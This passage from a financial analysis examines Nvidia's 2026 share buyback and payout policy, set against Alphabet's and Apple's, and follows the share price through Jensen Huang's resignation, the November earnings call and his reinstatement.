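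Cramer similarly named Luca Maestri, Apple's former finance chief, as the model for Nvidia's managers, because Apple has cut its share count by more than 40% since 2011. If Nvidia cut its share count by 2.8% a year, it would need about 18 years to do the same.

The comparison with Apple could still prove right if Nvidia's growth slows gently. Nvidia would then look more like Apple in 2016, with large profits, modest growth and investors worried about what managers will do with the money. A steady buyback would be more valuable then than it is now.

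### Paying for the buildout and the shareholders

Hoffman contrasted Nvidia, which bet that it could both invest and buy back shares, with Alphabet, which stopped its buybacks in 2026 as it spent heavily on data centers.

Alphabet couldn't have continued its buyback without a big increase in cash flow, new borrowing or a large withdrawal from savings. In 2025 its operations produced about $165 billion in cash, and it spent $91 billion of that on property and equipment. In February 2026 it forecast capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for the year, more than its operations had produced in all of 2025.

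Nvidia spent 6% of its cash from operations on property, equipment and intangible assets in the first half of fiscal 2027. Its customers pay for the data center buildings and power, and buy much of the equipment inside from Nvidia. Some of the money that big technology companies used to spend on buying back their own shares now goes to Nvidia, which uses part of it for its own buybacks.

But capital spending leaves out Nvidia's stakes in other companies. If those count as investment, Nvidia reinvested 53% of its operating cash in the first half, net of the stakes it sold. Alphabet's capital spending in 2025 was a similar 55% of its operating cash. Nvidia also paid out 61% of its operating cash to shareholders, and it borrowed to cover the shortfall.

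Hoffman's description is therefore accurate for now, but borrowing has only postponed Nvidia's choice between the two uses. If revenue grows as forecast and customers pay on time, the cash could cover both in fiscal 2028. If not, Nvidia will have to make the same kind of decision as Alphabet, probably while its customers are cutting back too.

### Investors who wanted something different

Cramer was the clearest advocate of more buybacks. When Nvidia announced the increase, he said it would change the path of the shares if Nvidia was "active and in there every day." His concern about the pace was reasonable, since at fiscal 2026's rate of buying, the new total would last almost six years.

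But daily buying probably wouldn't have the effect he hoped for. In the four weeks after the announcement, Nvidia spent about $7.7 billion on its shares, or roughly $385 million per trading day. At 2025 trading volumes, that was less than 2% of the shares changing hands. Even if Nvidia bought fast enough to finish the program on time, its purchases would be only about 3%. Buying on that scale reduces the share count over time, but on any given day, trades by investors who change their minds about AI can easily outweigh it.

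The analysts Axios described in May hoped larger payouts would attract buyers to Nvidia's shares, which were much cheaper relative to earnings than those of chipmakers such as Intel and AMD. Payouts grew, but four months later the shares' price relative to earnings was at its lowest in more than a decade, so small payouts were probably not the main reason for the low price.

Critics' argument against circular financing implies that Nvidia should invest less in its customers, whatever it does with the savings. Burry objected to the buyback itself, because he thought it mostly offset shares given to employees.

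There is also a case for holding more cash until a downturn, when it can buy more shares. Nvidia spent $7.7 billion on repurchases in the four weeks after the announcement, which would have bought 34 million shares at about $225 each. At the late-November price, the same money would have bought 52 million, though nobody knew in September that the price would fall by a third.

Kress said on the August earnings call that Nvidia intended to increase its payouts and "return excess free cash flow net of strategic uses." This means suppliers, acquisitions and investments in AI companies come first, and shareholders get what remains, with half of free cash flow as the minimum. Investors who want a larger payout therefore have to persuade Nvidia that one of those uses isn't worth the money.

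### Huang's resignation and the fall in the share price

By the time Huang resigned on 12 November, investors had other things to worry about. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies in which technology has a heavy weight, fell about 10% between late September and the start of December, from 30,375 to 27,270. Shares of chip and AI companies generally fell further. Nvidia fell further still:

| Date | Share price | Change since 25 September |
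| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 September, close | $225.07 | |
| 28 September, late morning | $228.80 | +2% |
| 12 November, low point | below $166 | at least −26% |
| 18 November | about $154 | −32% |
| 27 November, start of trading | $149.30 | −34% |

(The prices for 12 and 18 November come from Nvidia's market value, divided by 24.1 billion shares.)

The last price is from EconoTimes. It fits well with Nvidia's market value of $3.7 trillion nine days earlier, so it is probably right.

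On the morning of the resignation, Nvidia's shares opened 12% to 14% lower but were down about 4% by midday, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026). The company's market value dropped below $4 trillion that day. If the shares fell no more than 14% that day, they had closed at no more than $193 the day before, already down at least 14% since September. The scandal that led to the resignation may have caused some of that earlier fall, but the general sell-off had started before it.

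Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* that the board had been investigating Huang's relationship with a technology executive whom US officials reportedly believed to be a Chinese spy. The scandal bears directly on Nvidia's cash in only one respect, which is that the company could face fines or tighter limits on sales if investigators found it had broken export rules. *Jensen Huang's Capitol Hill Testimony* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reported that Huang told members of Congress under oath in December that he had shared no secrets and that Nvidia had complied with the rules. It called the coming transcript of his closed-door testimony the real risk for shareholders.

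Nvidia didn't mention the buyback or the dividend when it announced the resignation. It appointed Kress, who remained chief financial officer, as interim chief executive and Harvey Jones, a former head of Synopsys, as the board's first chair. Jones said he expected operations, customer commitments and the product roadmap to continue without interruption.

Kress confirmed the buyback five days later. On the November earnings call, Nvidia still planned to use the remaining $227 billion by the end of fiscal 2028, according to Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese summary and translation of the call. Nvidia also left the dividend unchanged. Kress said the company would remain disciplined and selective in supporting AI cloud companies, and she didn't announce any shift of money between that support and shareholder returns.

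Revenue was about 6% above the $109.1 billion that analysts expected, and the January forecast also beat their estimate of $125.1 billion. Wheatley reported that the shares rose more than 4% in late trading, ending a weeklong slide. The reaction was bigger than the one to the buyback in September, although the results also reassured people about the leadership.

Kress also said on the call that she expected the gross margin to recover from between 71% and 72% in the January quarter to between 72% and 73% in fiscal 2028. On $741 billion of revenue, each additional percentage point adds about $7 billion to pre-tax profit.

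Kress also took questions about politics. Democrats had done well in the November midterm elections, and investors worried that new rules could reduce demand for computing. She replied that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, would keep demand growing through 2027 and 2028. Her answer doesn't seem to have settled investors' concerns, since the shares were lower ten days after the call than on the day after it.

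Jones told analysts on the same call that the board did not intend to bring Huang back, and Euronews reported this in its headline, *Nvidia beats forecasts and rules out Huang's return as CEO* (2026). The board had already hired the recruitment firm Heidrick & Struggles to find a successor. It reinstated Huang on 22 November, five days later.

That reversal is a reason to be cautious about the board's other stated plans. The board can change its plan to finish the buyback by January 2028 just as quickly. Nvidia's record on the buyback itself is better, since it spent about $22 billion on its shares in the October quarter. Kress said at the UBS conference on 1 December that Nvidia's plans were "completely still intact," according to EconoTimes.

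If she is right about the business, the fall in the share price makes the plan more valuable. At $149.30, the remaining $227.3 billion would buy about 1.5 billion shares, or 6.3% of the company, compared with 4.1% at $231. That would raise earnings per share by 3.4% at the October quarter's profit, up from 1.0%. The shares would trade at about 11 times September's estimates of forward earnings, the same multiple as Apple's in 2016.

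Investors who sold at that price were presumably less sure that the profits would last.
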